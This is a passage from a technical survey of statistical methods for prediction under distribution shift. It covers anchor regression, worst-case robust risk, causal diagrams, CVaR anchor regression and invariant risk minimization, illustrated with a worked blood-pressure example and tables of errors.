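They then define the *worst-case robust risk* of a predictor as the largest worst-case risk it can have over the allowed shifts, across all models that fit the sources equally well and respect the bound. This risk is finite, and it can be computed from the sources even when the ordinary worst-case risk cannot. Its smallest value over all predictors is the best guarantee any method could give with this information.

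Let γ be the squared strength of the shifts in familiar directions, as in anchor regression, and let γ′ be the squared strength in new ones. Theorem 3.1 says that the worst-case robust risk of b is

R₀(b) + γ·(β_F − b)′M(β_F − b) + γ′·(c + |b_new|)².

R₀(b) is the error in the reference domain, the matrix M describes the familiar shifts we want to cover, and b_new is the part of b along the new directions in which the target may shift.

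The first two terms are the worst-case risk for familiar shifts. The third comes from the most harmful model that the sources allow. The increase in error depends on the distance between the true coefficients and b along the new directions. That distance is greatest, at c plus the length of b_new, when the unfamiliar part of the true vector has its full length c and points opposite to b_new.

In the example, b_new is b₂. With c = 1, the third term is γ′(1 + |b₂|)², and the model with a = −1 is the most harmful for (1, 1). In that model, a higher laboratory value lowers the outcome but raises the prediction. With X₁ held at t = 0 and X₂ shifted by 10, the errors in that model are 403 for (1, 1), 326.4 for least squares and 105 for (1, 0).

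Once the new shifts are large enough, the best choice is b₂ = 0. The problem then reduces to the earlier one with a single covariate, and the smallest worst-case robust risk is

γ′ + 5 − 4/(γ + 2).

As γ grows, this approaches γ′ + 5, so protecting against changes in dosing still adds only a bounded amount to the risk. But the risk grows linearly with γ′, and no choice of coefficients prevents this. In general, for large shifts in new directions, the best achievable risk is c²γ′ plus a term that levels off as γ grows.

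Kostin and colleagues say that the best predictor "abstains" in the new directions if the shifts there are large. It still makes a prediction for every patient, but b_new is zero, so changes along those directions don't affect it. b_new is zero because zero lies in the middle of the possible causal coefficients. If we knew that a laboratory value could only raise the outcome, and that a was between 0 and 1, the middle would be ½. For shifts of 10, the best predictor with b₁ = 1 would then be the compromise (1, ½), with a worst case of 28.5 instead of 105.

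For small new shifts, ignoring X₂ would waste its information about severity. With unlimited protection along X₁, and a between −1 and 1, the best second coefficient is

b₂ = (2 − γ′)/(2 + γ′)

as long as γ′ is at most 2, and zero after that. It falls from 1 with no new shifts to ⅓ at γ′ = 1. Abstaining is therefore optimal once X₂ can move by about 1.4, which is the standard deviation of X₂ within each source. The theorem gives a general threshold that is sufficient but not always necessary. In this example it is γ′ = 8, or a shift of about 2.8.

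Anchor regression lacks the third term of the formula. It is nearly optimal when new shifts are tiny, but its worst-case robust risk grows faster than necessary as they get larger. Per unit of γ′, the risk grows by (1 + 1)² = 4 for (1, 1) and by 1.8² = 3.24 for least squares, although a rate of 1 is possible. Kostin and colleagues derive these rates for anchor regression and DRIG in general. Both methods are suboptimal for large new shifts unless their coefficients are zero in the new directions. Which of them does better than least squares depends on the problem.

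### The bound on the coefficients

The limit C has to come from outside the data. If the familiar part of the coefficients is longer than C, the sources show that C is too small, but they provide no such check for the unfamiliar part, which is the part that matters here.

The choice of C also strongly affects the guarantee. With C = √2, the best achievable risk for X₂ shifts of up to 10 is about 105 with unlimited protection along X₁. With C = 5, c² rises from 1 to 24, and the risk rises to 2,405. A cautious bound can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful. The predictor is less sensitive to C. It abstains at b₂ = 0 under both bounds, and a larger bound only makes abstaining optimal at smaller shifts.

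A single bound C on the length of the vector also treats all the coefficients alike, so it depends on the units of the covariates. Putting the covariates on comparable scales makes C easier to interpret, but does not establish how strong an effect could be. Someone who knows that one laboratory value is merely a marker and another has a direct effect would do better to set a separate limit for each coefficient.

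Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 15 covariates and seven sources. One was the reference, and each of the others had a random mean shift of length 1, so six dimensions were familiar and nine were not. They chose the most harmful direction for the unfamiliar part of the causal coefficients. They compared least squares, anchor regression with the correct γ, and a predictor that minimizes an estimate of the worst-case robust risk.

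With shifts only in familiar directions, the errors of the two robust methods, anchor regression and the new predictor, levelled off as γ rose from 0 to 10, while the least-squares error kept rising in proportion to γ. A second test fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two unfamiliar dimensions, with γ′ rising from 0 to 2. At γ′ = 2, the new shifts had a total mean square of 4, compared with about 34 for the familiar ones. All three errors grew linearly with γ′, but the new predictor's error grew much more slowly than the other two and stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

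The simulation confirms that the theory works with finite samples, and that small shifts in new directions can matter more than large shifts in familiar ones. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since the simulated coefficients were the most harmful available. The new predictor also used the correct value for the strength of the new shifts. An experiment on gene-expression data, where nobody chose the coefficients, gave a similar ranking.

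### Using a causal diagram

If we knew that a laboratory value was only a marker, we could set a = 0 and use (1, 0), which has an error of 5 however far X₂ moves. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, study how to use such knowledge systematically. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables directly affect others and further marks show where hidden confounders may be present. The user also states, for each source, which variables may have a different mechanism in the target. With this information added, the diagram is called a *selection diagram*.

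Sometimes the diagram and the source data together determine a predictor's risk in the target. Often, several models agree with the diagram and reproduce the source distributions but give the predictor different target risks. *Partial transportability* then means finding an upper bound on the target risk that holds for all of these models.

For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues show how to compute the smallest such bound. Suppose the covariate X and the outcome Y are both binary. Whatever the hidden variables are, a patient's Y can respond to X in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combined with the two values of X, this gives eight types of patient, so eight probabilities, one for each type, describe a domain. Suppose also that the target shares the mechanism for Y with one source and the mechanism for X with another. The shared mechanisms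 and the source data put linear constraints on the target's probabilities, so a linear program gives the worst error a given classifier could have in the target.

The number of types grows quickly with the number of variables, so Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network. Networks for the same variable share parameters wherever the mechanism is the same according to the diagram. To find a robust classifier, the algorithm searches for the target on which the current classifier does worst, generates data from that target, and retrains the classifier on all the targets found so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse.

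An example from Jalaldoust and colleagues shows why a diagram can do better than a rule of always using the causes. The outcome depends on ten binary causes and a hidden variable. One covariate, W, reflects the hidden variable very accurately in the sources but not in the target. Another, Z, is an effect of the outcome, usually equals it, and has the same mechanism in every domain. A classifier that uses the causes and W has errors of 1% and 4% in the two sources and 49% in the target. Using the causes alone gives an error of 20% in all three domains. Predicting that the outcome equals Z gives errors of 3% and 5% in the sources and 4% in the target, and this is the rule their algorithm returned.

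Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested their algorithm on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was at least five, and the colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed the relationship between colour and label to change in any way. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label. Random guessing has an error of 0.5. Their algorithm had a worst-case error of about 0.25, the same as a classifier trained on images without colour. They point out that the comparison is uneven because the other methods could not use the diagram.

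Kostin and colleagues assume that the relationships are linear, that shifts add to the covariates, and that the coefficients and shifts are limited in size. They describe their setting as the more agnostic of the two because it does not require prior knowledge of the causal structure, such as a diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues need that knowledge but make no assumption about the form of the relationships. They also don't need a limit like C, because a classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1.

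The two approaches also use differences between the sources differently. In the linear model, two hospitals with different dosing policies provide information about all larger changes in dosing. In a selection diagram, a mechanism that may differ between the target and every source can change in almost any way, however the sources differ. The predictor's protection comes from the mechanisms that the diagram specifies as unchanged. If the user leaves out an arrow from X₂ to Y because the laboratory value seems to be only a marker, the resulting predictor is safe against any shift of X₂ only if that judgement is right. If the causal coefficient is really 1, the predictor's error at a shift of 10 is 105, and nothing in the sources would have revealed the mistake.

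## Choosing the directions and the strength of protection

Anchor regression works without a causal diagram, but the user has to choose the anchor A, which sets the directions of protection, and γ, which sets the strength. The theorem holds for any choice, including one that protects against the wrong shifts.

### The choice of anchor

Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing the anchor to match the kind of robustness one wants. The anchor should encode the location for robustness across locations, and the batch for robustness across experimental batches.

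The choice of anchor can change the predictor substantially. Suppose the records in the running example come from two hospitals over two years. The hospitals differ in dosing policy, which adds ±1 to X, and the years differ in how ill the patients are, which adds ±1 to H. Every combination of hospital and year is equally common, and least squares gives b = 2. If we use the hospital as the anchor, the differences between years count as ordinary noise, and the coefficient is (γ + 7)/(γ + 3), which approaches 1 as γ grows. If we use the year instead, the coefficient is (3γ + 5)/(γ + 3), which approaches 3.

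| Anchor, with unlimited γ | b | Error when dosing shifts by 10 | Error when severity shifts by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 5 | 405 |
| Year | 3 | 405 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 103 | 103 |

All three rows use the same data. The first row is the right choice for using the predictor at a new hospital, and the second is the right choice for using it at the same hospitals next year, provided that future hospitals and years differ in the same ways as past ones.

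A patient's ward is a poor anchor if doctors assign wards by severity, because the anchor then depends on another variable. The predictor does not use the anchor, so only the training data need to contain it.

Preprocessing can make an anchor useless. Rothenhäusler and colleagues analysed gene activity in 13 human tissues, where the tissue was an obvious anchor. But the measurements had already been normalized within each tissue, so each gene's average was the same in every tissue. The researchers instead used other variables as anchors, such as sex and the genotyping platform.

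A finer anchor reveals more differences but leaves fewer observations at each level. Londschien (2026) points out in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that sampling noise then weakens the penalty. The squared average of n residuals overestimates the true squared mean by the residual variance divided by n. With n observations at every level, this bias keeps the effective γ below n, however large the user sets γ. For example, with 25 patients per level, γ = 100 acts like a γ of about 20, and protection in the running example extends to a shift of about 4.5 instead of 10.

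### Noisy records of the anchor

Sometimes the anchor, the variable behind the differences, is missing from the data. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, give smoking habits and socioeconomic status as examples. They assume that the training data contain a *proxy* W, a noisy measurement of the anchor.

In the running example with sources at ±1, let W be A plus independent noise of variance 1. The anchor term for the residual r = Y − bX is E[rA]²/E[A²] = (1 − b)². With W in place of A, it becomes E[rW]²/E[W²] = (1 − b)²/2, because the noise doubles the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. The penalty is therefore half as large as it should be. Oberst and colleagues show that the guarantee then covers only shifts with

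t² ≤ 1 + (γ − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. Here ρ is ½, so γ = 100 protects against shifts of up to 7.1 instead of 10.

If we knew ρ, we could choose a larger γ to compensate, but Oberst and colleagues show that the data on X, Y and W do not determine ρ. Models with different values of ρ can fit the data equally well and have different optimal predictors. With several anchors, the noise also changes the shape of the robustness set, so no single γ corrects it. In one of their simulations, one anchor shifted three causes of Y and another shifted three effects of Y, and the proxy for the second anchor was much noisier. The noise made the effects of Y look more stable than they were, so the predictor gave them too much weight.

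Noise in the proxy matters less when the goal is unlimited protection. If the proxy responds to every component of the anchor, a residual is uncorrelated with the proxy exactly when it is uncorrelated with the anchor, so fitting with either one gives the same predictor in the limit of large γ.

For limited protection, a second proxy solves the problem. Let Z be A plus its own independent noise. Then

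E[rW]·E[rZ] / E[WZ] = (1 − b)²,

which is the original anchor term. The noise in W and the noise in Z are independent, so neither contributes to the average of WZ. Oberst and colleagues prove that this modified penalty restores the full robustness set. Each proxy has to respond to every component of the anchor, so one measurement of dosing policy and one of severity would not be enough. The errors also have to be independent, which rules out two database entries that clerks copied from the same form.

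### Setting the strength

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an interpretation of γ that needs no structural model. Suppose the anchor A is continuous and X, Y and A have a joint normal distribution. The error at a given value of A is the residual variance that A doesn't explain, plus the square of the residual's mean at that value. Across values of A, this mean has a normal distribution with variance E[r_A²], so its square is below 3.84·E[r_A²] with 95% probability (3.84 is 1.96²). The anchor objective with γ = 3.84 is therefore the 95% quantile of the error across values of A. Least squares, with γ = 1, minimizes the 68% quantile.

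On this interpretation, γ = 100 corresponds to an anchor value ten standard deviations from the mean, which a normal distribution practically never produces. We therefore cannot justify protection at t = 10 by how often such shifts occurred among the sources.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using the normal distribution to set γ in practice. They tested this rule on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, which they predicted from the weather, with each day as a level of the anchor. The best γ was about 2 for the 90% quantile of the daily error, where the rule gives 2.71, and about 0.35 for the 5% quantile, where the rule gives 0.004. At the 90% quantile, the best γ reduced the error by 10% compared with least squares, but this slightly overstates the improvement because they chose γ on the test data.

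The recommended way to choose γ is cross-validation that leaves out whole levels of the anchor, which here are hospitals. The user picks a quantile, such as 90%, and splits the data so that no hospital is in both the training and test parts. For each candidate γ, the user fits the predictor on the training part and computes the chosen quantile of the errors at the test hospitals. The user repeats this over several splits and keeps the γ with the smallest average quantile. The procedure assumes that future differences between hospitals will resemble those in the data.

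Because of this assumption, we cannot use the procedure to determine how much protection we need for a target farther away. Suppose that we have many hospitals in the running example, with shifts spread symmetrically between −2 and 2. At a left-out hospital with shift t, the best coefficient is (t² + 4)/(t² + 2). Even at the most extreme hospitals, the best coefficient is b = 4/3, which has an error of 4.33, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. At t = 10, however, b = 4/3 has an error of 15, while the causal coefficient still has an error of 5. Cross-validation will reject the causal coefficient whatever quantile we choose, because b = 4/3 has a lower error at every hospital we have.

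For a distant target, we have to choose γ by judging how far the target could move relative to the sources. We can still use the source data to measure how much this protection increases error on the sources. We can also fit a predictor on the hospitals with small shifts and check whether its error at the others grows with the square of the shift, as the linear model predicts.

Oberst and colleagues predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities, holding out one season at a time for testing and using temperature as a proxy. For each city and test season, they chose γ between 1 and 41 by leaving out each of the other three seasons in turn. They selected 1, which is least squares, in eleven of the 20 cases and 41 in the other nine. In those nine cases, the average error was 0.531, compared with 0.537 for least squares, and six of the nine had a lower error than least squares. With only three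 seasons to compare, the choice between no protection and the maximum can depend on a single unusual season.

### Rare shifts

The anchor penalty is an average, so a rare shift has little influence on it. Increasing γ gives such a shift more weight, but it also extends protection in every other familiar direction. Weighting all hospitals equally helps if the unusual hospitals are small, but not if there are only a few of them.

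Londschien proposes a different penalty. For source e with weight wₑ, let μₑ(b) be the mean of the residual and σₑ²(b) its variance. In this notation, ordinary anchor regression minimizes

Σₑ wₑσₑ²(b) + γ·Σₑ wₑμₑ(b)².

*CVaR anchor regression* leaves the first sum unchanged and replaces the second with the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of μₑ(b)², which is its average over the worst fraction α of the sources. At α = 1, the method is ordinary anchor regression.

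Londschien proves that the new objective equals the worst-case error over a union of ordinary robustness sets, one for each reweighting of the sources that multiplies no source's weight by more than 1/α. If α is no larger than the smallest source weight, the union contains exactly the weighted averages of the source shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. With γ = 1, it therefore includes every shift in the training data, however rare.

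In one of Londschien's examples, hospitals with 90% of the patients shift the first of two covariates by ±1, and hospitals with the other 10% shift the second by ±3. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The ordinary robustness set is therefore a circle, and it reaches the rare shifts only at γ = 10. At that size, it also covers shifts of 3 in the first covariate, although no source shifted it by more than 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the new set is a diamond that extends to 1 in the first direction and 3 in the second.

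The outcome in this example is the sum of two hidden confounders, one for each covariate, plus noise that has variance 2 at the common hospitals and 1 at the rare ones. Solving for the coefficients gives the following errors:

| Method | Error at common hospitals | Error at rare hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
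| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression does better than anchor regression with γ = 10 at both kinds of hospital. Group DRO barely differs from least squares, because noise at the common hospitals makes their total error as large as at the rare ones. The CVaR penalty contains only the mean residuals, so a hospital does not get more weight just because its outcomes are noisy. But this also means the guarantee assumes the average noise level of the training data. If a hospital with a rare shift also has unusually noisy outcomes, its error can exceed the bound.

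The new method offers no advantage when the shifts have a normal distribution or any other with elliptical contours. It then gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ (about 4.4 times as large for normal shifts and α = 0.1), but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Small hospitals are also a problem because sampling noise alone can put them among the worst.

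Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, training on six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. The anchor was the pickup zone. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones, with a similar average error. The test is fairly demanding because the method learned from differences between places, but the main shift was over time.

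### Differences made from a single data set

When there is only one source domain and it contains no anchor, there are no differences to learn from. Yang and colleagues use synthetic domains to supply these differences, assuming that the noise in Y is independent of the causal prediction.

For a candidate predictor, the method sorts the patients by predicted value. For every cut-off s, it compares the mean squared error among patients with predictions below s with the error among all patients. If the two errors are equal at every cut-off, no reweighting of patients by predicted value can change the predictor's error. The penalty is an average of the squared differences over all cut-offs, with more weight on cut-offs with more patients below them. The user multiplies this penalty by a parameter λ.

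Under the assumption, the causal predictor has a penalty of zero, but other predictors may too. In the blood-pressure example, the assumption holds within each hospital and the variables are jointly normal, so the least-squares predictor, which averages the dose and the cuff reading, has a residual that is independent of both. Its penalty is therefore also zero, and its error is half that of the dose alone, so the method selects it for every λ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this failure and exclude it by requiring that no predictor with a penalty of zero be correlated with the noise in Y. One cannot test this condition with a single data set.

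Even without it, the method has a robustness guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that the penalized error equals a worst case over reweightings of the patients by predicted value, minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. A larger λ reduces this term for large reweightings. Some of the weights may be negative, as with signed mixtures, and the result is then an upper bound for the genuine distributions.

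Reweighting changes how common each kind of patient is, but it leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged and cannot create patients unlike any in the data. In the running example, a change of dosing policy alters the distribution of Y given X, so the guarantee does not cover the target at t = 10. Anchor regression and DRIG cover such changes, but they need several observed domains or an anchor. With several domains, Yang and colleagues protect against both kinds of shift by computing their penalty within each domain and adding it to the DRIG objective.

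### Some data from the target

Even a little information about the target can be more useful than a better choice of γ. Oberst and colleagues let the user specify the anchor's mean and covariance in the target, then minimize the expected error there. If we know that t will be 10 in the running example, the best predictor is 2X − 10, which has an error of 3, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. But if t stays at 0, the error of this predictor is 103. In the nine pollution cases, using the test season's temperatures this way gave an average error of 0.525, compared with 0.531 for ordinary anchor regression.

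Covariates from the target are easier to obtain than outcomes, but they may not show which kind of shift occurred. If X averages 10 at a new hospital, either dosing or severity could have shifted by 10. Y would average 10 if dosing shifted and 30 if severity did. Since Y has a standard deviation of 3.3 within a hospital, the outcomes of one or two patients would leave little doubt about which one shifted.

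Shen and colleagues developed two versions of DRIG that use target data. DRIG-A uses a sample from the target to set the method's hyperparameters. DRIG-A+ replaces the single number γ with a matrix, so that the strength of protection can vary more flexibly between directions. It sets the matrix using many target records without outcomes and a few with outcomes. Shen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited source data, DRIG-A+ has a smaller error in the target than least squares fitted to the target sample.

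If we have outcomes from the target, we could also ignore the sources and fit a regression to the target alone. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge improves on this. In their setup, the user has a list of covariate sets that may have a stable relation to the outcome. The user fits one linear predictor per set on the source data, then uses n labelled patients from the target to choose among the predictors.

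The answer depends on the *margins*, the differences in target error between the best predictor on the list and the others. If every margin is larger than about log(k)/n for a list of k predictors, their procedure can match the best one, and it does no worse than learning from the target alone. This also requires enough source data and a limit on how much the distribution of the covariates changes. In favourable cases, the number of labelled patients needed to come within ε of the best error falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of covariates. With 15 covariates and ε = 0.01, it would fall from the order of 1,500 to the order of 15. Ordinary cross-validation may not be enough, because it can require margins of order 1/√n.

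If the margin is smaller than about log(k)/n, no algorithm can reliably find the better predictor, even with unlimited source data. In the blood-pressure example, one candidate predictor uses the dose alone and the other also uses the cuff reading. If the cuffs at the new hospital read 10 units too high, their errors are 1 and 25.5, and very few patients are needed to choose correctly. If the cuffs read 1.4 units too high, both errors are close to 1 and the choice hardly matters. Between these cases, a wrong choice adds little error, but Kostin and colleagues show that this extra error can be enough to cancel the benefit of the causal knowledge. They also show that large shifts produce large margins in linear structural models, so the knowledge is most useful when the target is far from the sources.

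## Nonlinear models and neural networks

In a linear model, data from two hospitals with different dosing policies determine the effect of every dose, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. Without linearity, data on low doses don't determine the effect of high ones.

Suppose that the drug in the running example has no additional effect above X = 6:

Y ← min(X, 6) + 2H + eY.

With sources at −1 and +1, only about one patient in 10,000 has an X above 6, so this model would be almost impossible to tell from the original one with a realistic sample. If the noise were bounded and X never exceeded 6 in the sources, the two models would be indistinguishable even with unlimited data. But at t = 10, nearly every patient has an X above 6. If the effect stops at 6, the predictor X has an error of about 19 at t = 10 and min(X, 6) has an error of 5. If the effect continues, X has an error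 of 5 and min(X, 6) has an error of about 27.

The source data also have fewer predictors to rule out when the model is linear. With unlimited γ, anchor regression requires the average residual to be the same in both sources. The only predictor of the form bX that meets this requirement has b = 1, but if curves are allowed, x + c(x² − 3) meets it for every c, because the average of X² is 3 in both sources. At t = 10 the average of X² is 102, so this predictor is off by 99c on average.

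### Inside and beyond the observed range

Christiansen and colleagues study the model Y = f(X) + noise, where f can be nonlinear and the noise can depend on hidden confounders. They first assume that we can determine f over the range of X in the sources, for example with an instrument. The sources then also determine the min-max predictor for targets in which X stays within this range, in either of two cases. In the first, every intervention leaves the hidden confounder's influence on X unchanged, as a shift does. In the second, at least one intervention removes this influence, for example by setting X to a fixed value.

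The condition excludes interventions that create a new link between X and the hidden confounder. Suppose that a new hospital doses strictly by severity, so that X ← κH in the running example. Then Y equals (1 + 2/κ)X + eY, and a predictor with this coefficient would have an error of 1. But nobody observes H, so we can't determine κ from the sources, and we can't determine the best predictor for the new hospital. A predictor bX has the error ((1 − b)κ + 2)² + 1. Depending on κ, this error can be arbitrarily large unless b = 1, which gives the causal predictor and a constant error of 5. Christiansen and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a family of linear models.

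For targets beyond the observed range, we need a restriction on f that lets its values inside the range determine its values outside. For example, f could be a weighted sum of known functions, such as a polynomial of fixed degree, or a smooth function that continues as a straight line beyond the range. Under either restriction, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to targets arbitrarily far from the sources by any reasonable measure of distance.

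The two restrictions can give different predictions from the same data. If f(x) = x²/12 for x between −6 and 6, a quadratic continuation gives 8.3 at x = 10 and 33.3 at x = 20, while a straight continuation gives 7 and 17. Both fit the source data equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the drug.

A weaker restriction is that f is nowhere steeper than some K. Each such function can rise or fall by at most Kδ over a distance δ beyond the range, so two that agree at the edge can be at most 2Kδ apart at that distance. If a hospital sets X to a fixed value at that distance, a predictor that satisfies the restriction and equals f inside the range has an error at most 4K²δ² above the minimum. With K = 1 and X set to 10, four units beyond the range, this bound is 64. If the predictor stays flat beyond the range, it is at most Kδ from f, and the bound in this example falls to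 16. Models built from decision trees stay flat beyond the range.

If f can be any continuous function, no guarantee is possible. Christiansen and colleagues show that for any predictor and any number c, some model fits the sources perfectly and gives the predictor a worst-case error more than c above the minimum.

They prove a similar result for the anchor. Suppose that f is linear but X can respond to A in any continuous way, and that A lies between −1 and 1 in the sources. Then we can't determine how far A = 3 would move X, and any predictor other than the causal one may do arbitrarily badly. This doesn't affect unlimited protection, but to justify a compromise such as γ = 5, we have to judge how far X itself could move. The same problem arises when the anchor is a hospital label, because a new hospital's label does not appear in the sources.

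Christiansen and colleagues developed NILE to estimate a curved f. It fits a smooth curve inside the observed range, extends it as a straight line outside, and penalizes any relation between the residual and the anchor. The curve has many coefficients, so the method needs equally many instruments, which it creates by applying different transformations to the anchor. This works for a continuous anchor, but an anchor with two values has only two independent transformations, a constant and the anchor itself. Data from two hospitals can therefore determine an intercept and a slope but not a curve.

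In simulations with 200 observations each, NILE predicted slightly worse inside the observed range than an instrumental-variable method with no rule for extending the curve, but better under strong interventions outside that range. The simulated functions did continue as straight lines, as NILE assumes, so these results measure the benefit of that assumption when it is correct.

### Invariant risk minimization

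With images, it is hard even to say which covariates are the causes, because single pixels don't cause the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features, together with a predictor w that uses these features. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), solves

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),

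subject to the condition that, for every source e, no other predictor on the same features has a smaller risk there than w. Here w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The problem is *bi-level*, because checking the condition for a given Φ requires solving another optimization problem in each source.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example with the same causal chain as the blood-pressure example. A cause X₁ has variance v, the outcome is Y ← X₁ + noise of variance v, and the effect is X₂ ← Y + noise of variance 1. The two sources have v = 10 and v = 20. Least squares gives X₂ the coefficient v/(v + 1), which is 0.91 in the first source and 0.95 in the second. If Φ retains both variables, no single w is best in both sources. If Φ retains only X₁, the best coefficient is 1 in both, so IRM discards X₂.

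Minimizing the largest source risk doesn't have this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the source risks, and every such average favours a large coefficient on X₂. They write that robust learning covers interpolations between the sources, whereas IRM "buys extrapolation powers". In the example, even setting X₂ to a million doesn't affect the predictor that uses only X₁.

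The bi-level problem is too difficult to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They treat the network's output Φ(X) as the prediction and ask whether multiplying it by a number other than 1 would reduce the risk in any source. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

For the squared error, the derivative is −2 times the average of (Y − Φ(X))·Φ(X). The penalty is therefore zero if the product of residual and prediction averages to zero in every source.

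In the running example, this average is b(5 − 3b) for the predictor bX in both sources. It is 2 at the causal coefficient and zero at the least-squares coefficient b = 5/3, so IRMv1 returns 5/3 for every λ. IRM aims for an invariant mean of Y given the features, which the causal predictor does not have here because of the hidden confounder. Anchor regression only requires the residual to be uncorrelated with A.

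Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM can succeed when the representation and the predictor are both linear. If there are d covariates and the representation retains r independent combinations of them, a predictor that satisfies the condition in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different sources also satisfies it in every other domain. With ten covariates, this requires more than 7 sources if r = 5 and more than 19 if r = 1. Two sources were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a corresponding theorem for nonlinear representations.

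### Predictors that only appear invariant

The IRMv1 penalty depends on one average per source, so it can be zero even if the mean of Y at a given predicted value differs between sources. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) is about this problem, which occurs even with two binary covariates.

Let Y be +1 for patients who deteriorate and −1 for the others, with both equally common. A laboratory test gives the correct sign for 90% of patients in every hospital. A monitor alarm is correct for 90% of patients at the first training hospital and 80% at the second, and its mistakes are independent of the test's. The best predictor that uses only the test is invariant. It predicts ±0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.36 at every hospital. A second predictor also takes its sign from the test, but its magnitude is 0.956 when the alarm agrees with the test and 0.294 when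 it doesn't. This predictor has zero IRMv1 penalty at both training hospitals, with errors of 0.24 and 0.30, so its IRMv1 objective is lower than the invariant predictor's for every λ. At a hospital where the alarm is correct for only 10% of patients, the second predictor's error is 0.76.

This predictor's penalty would also be zero at that hospital, and at any other, regardless of the alarm's accuracy. Adding hospitals therefore cannot help the penalty detect it, although enough hospitals with inaccurate alarms would raise its average risk above 0.36.

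Having too few source domains is a separate problem that also affects the bi-level objective. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with a label Y = ±1 and two groups of features. The *invariant features* have the same relation to Y in every domain. The *environmental features* have mean μₑ when Y = 1 and −μₑ when Y = −1, with noise of variance σₑ², and both μₑ and σₑ² vary by domain. The predictor receives some transformation of all the features.

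A combination of environmental features can look invariant by coincidence. Suppose there are two such features, each with noise variance 1, and μₑ is (2, 1) at one hospital and (1, 2) at another. Their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 at both, so the best predictor based on the sum is the same at both and classifies 98% of patients correctly. At a new hospital with μₑ = (−2, −1), it would classify 2% correctly. A third source hospital with μₑ = (1, 1) would prevent this, because the sum has mean ±2 there and no other combination looks the same at all three hospitals.

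In general, a combination of environmental features with weights v looks invariant if v·μₑ/σₑ² is the same in every source. This gives one equation per source and one unknown per environmental feature, so a solution normally exists unless there are more sources than features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the transformation is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if the sources outnumber the environmental features, and otherwise relies on environmental features. In that case, some predictor that uses only environmental features has a lower source risk than the best invariant one. An image can have thousands of environmental features, while most studies have only a few sources.

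For nonlinear transformations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result much like the min(X, 6) example. There is a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the source data, so it nearly minimizes the penalized objective. But in any domain whose mean is far enough from the source means, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model for nearly all inputs. If the environmental features have the opposite relation to Y in such a domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. Avoiding this would require sources that roughly cover the space of possible domains, and ordinary training would also do well with such sources.

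Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each source, so larger samples would not help. They extend their results to several related objectives, including risk extrapolation, which penalizes the variance of the source risks. The nonlinear theorem shows that these objectives allow a bad predictor, but not that training a network would produce it. Training might tend to produce simpler predictors. A guarantee would have to assume this tendency, just as Christiansen and colleagues assume that a curve continues as a straight line.

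### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, try to improve IRMv1 when the sources are similar. They prove that if the source risks sum to at most δ, the squared derivative that IRMv1 penalizes is at most 2Lδ in each source, where L limits how fast the derivative can change. The bound holds because a risk cannot fall below zero, so a risk close to zero cannot have a steep slope. A large network that fits nearly every training example therefore has a small penalty whatever features it uses. Group DRO has the same difficulty with large networks.

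As a remedy, Yoshida and Slavakis give the sources signed weights, as risk extrapolation does, but apply the weights to the penalty instead of the risk. This requires a penalty that is linear in the source distribution, and the original is not, because it averages the derivative over patients and then squares the result. They instead square each patient's derivative and then average, which gives a penalty at least as large as the original. One version of their method uses the worst signed combination of these penalties. The other uses the sum of the penalties plus a multiple of their variance.

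They tested both versions on simulated data with five causes and five effects of Y. The two sources differed only in a number e, which sets the standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects. The table shows the average squared error of the five causal coefficients, whose true values are all 1.

| Values of e in the two sources | IRMv1 | Worst signed combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
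| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
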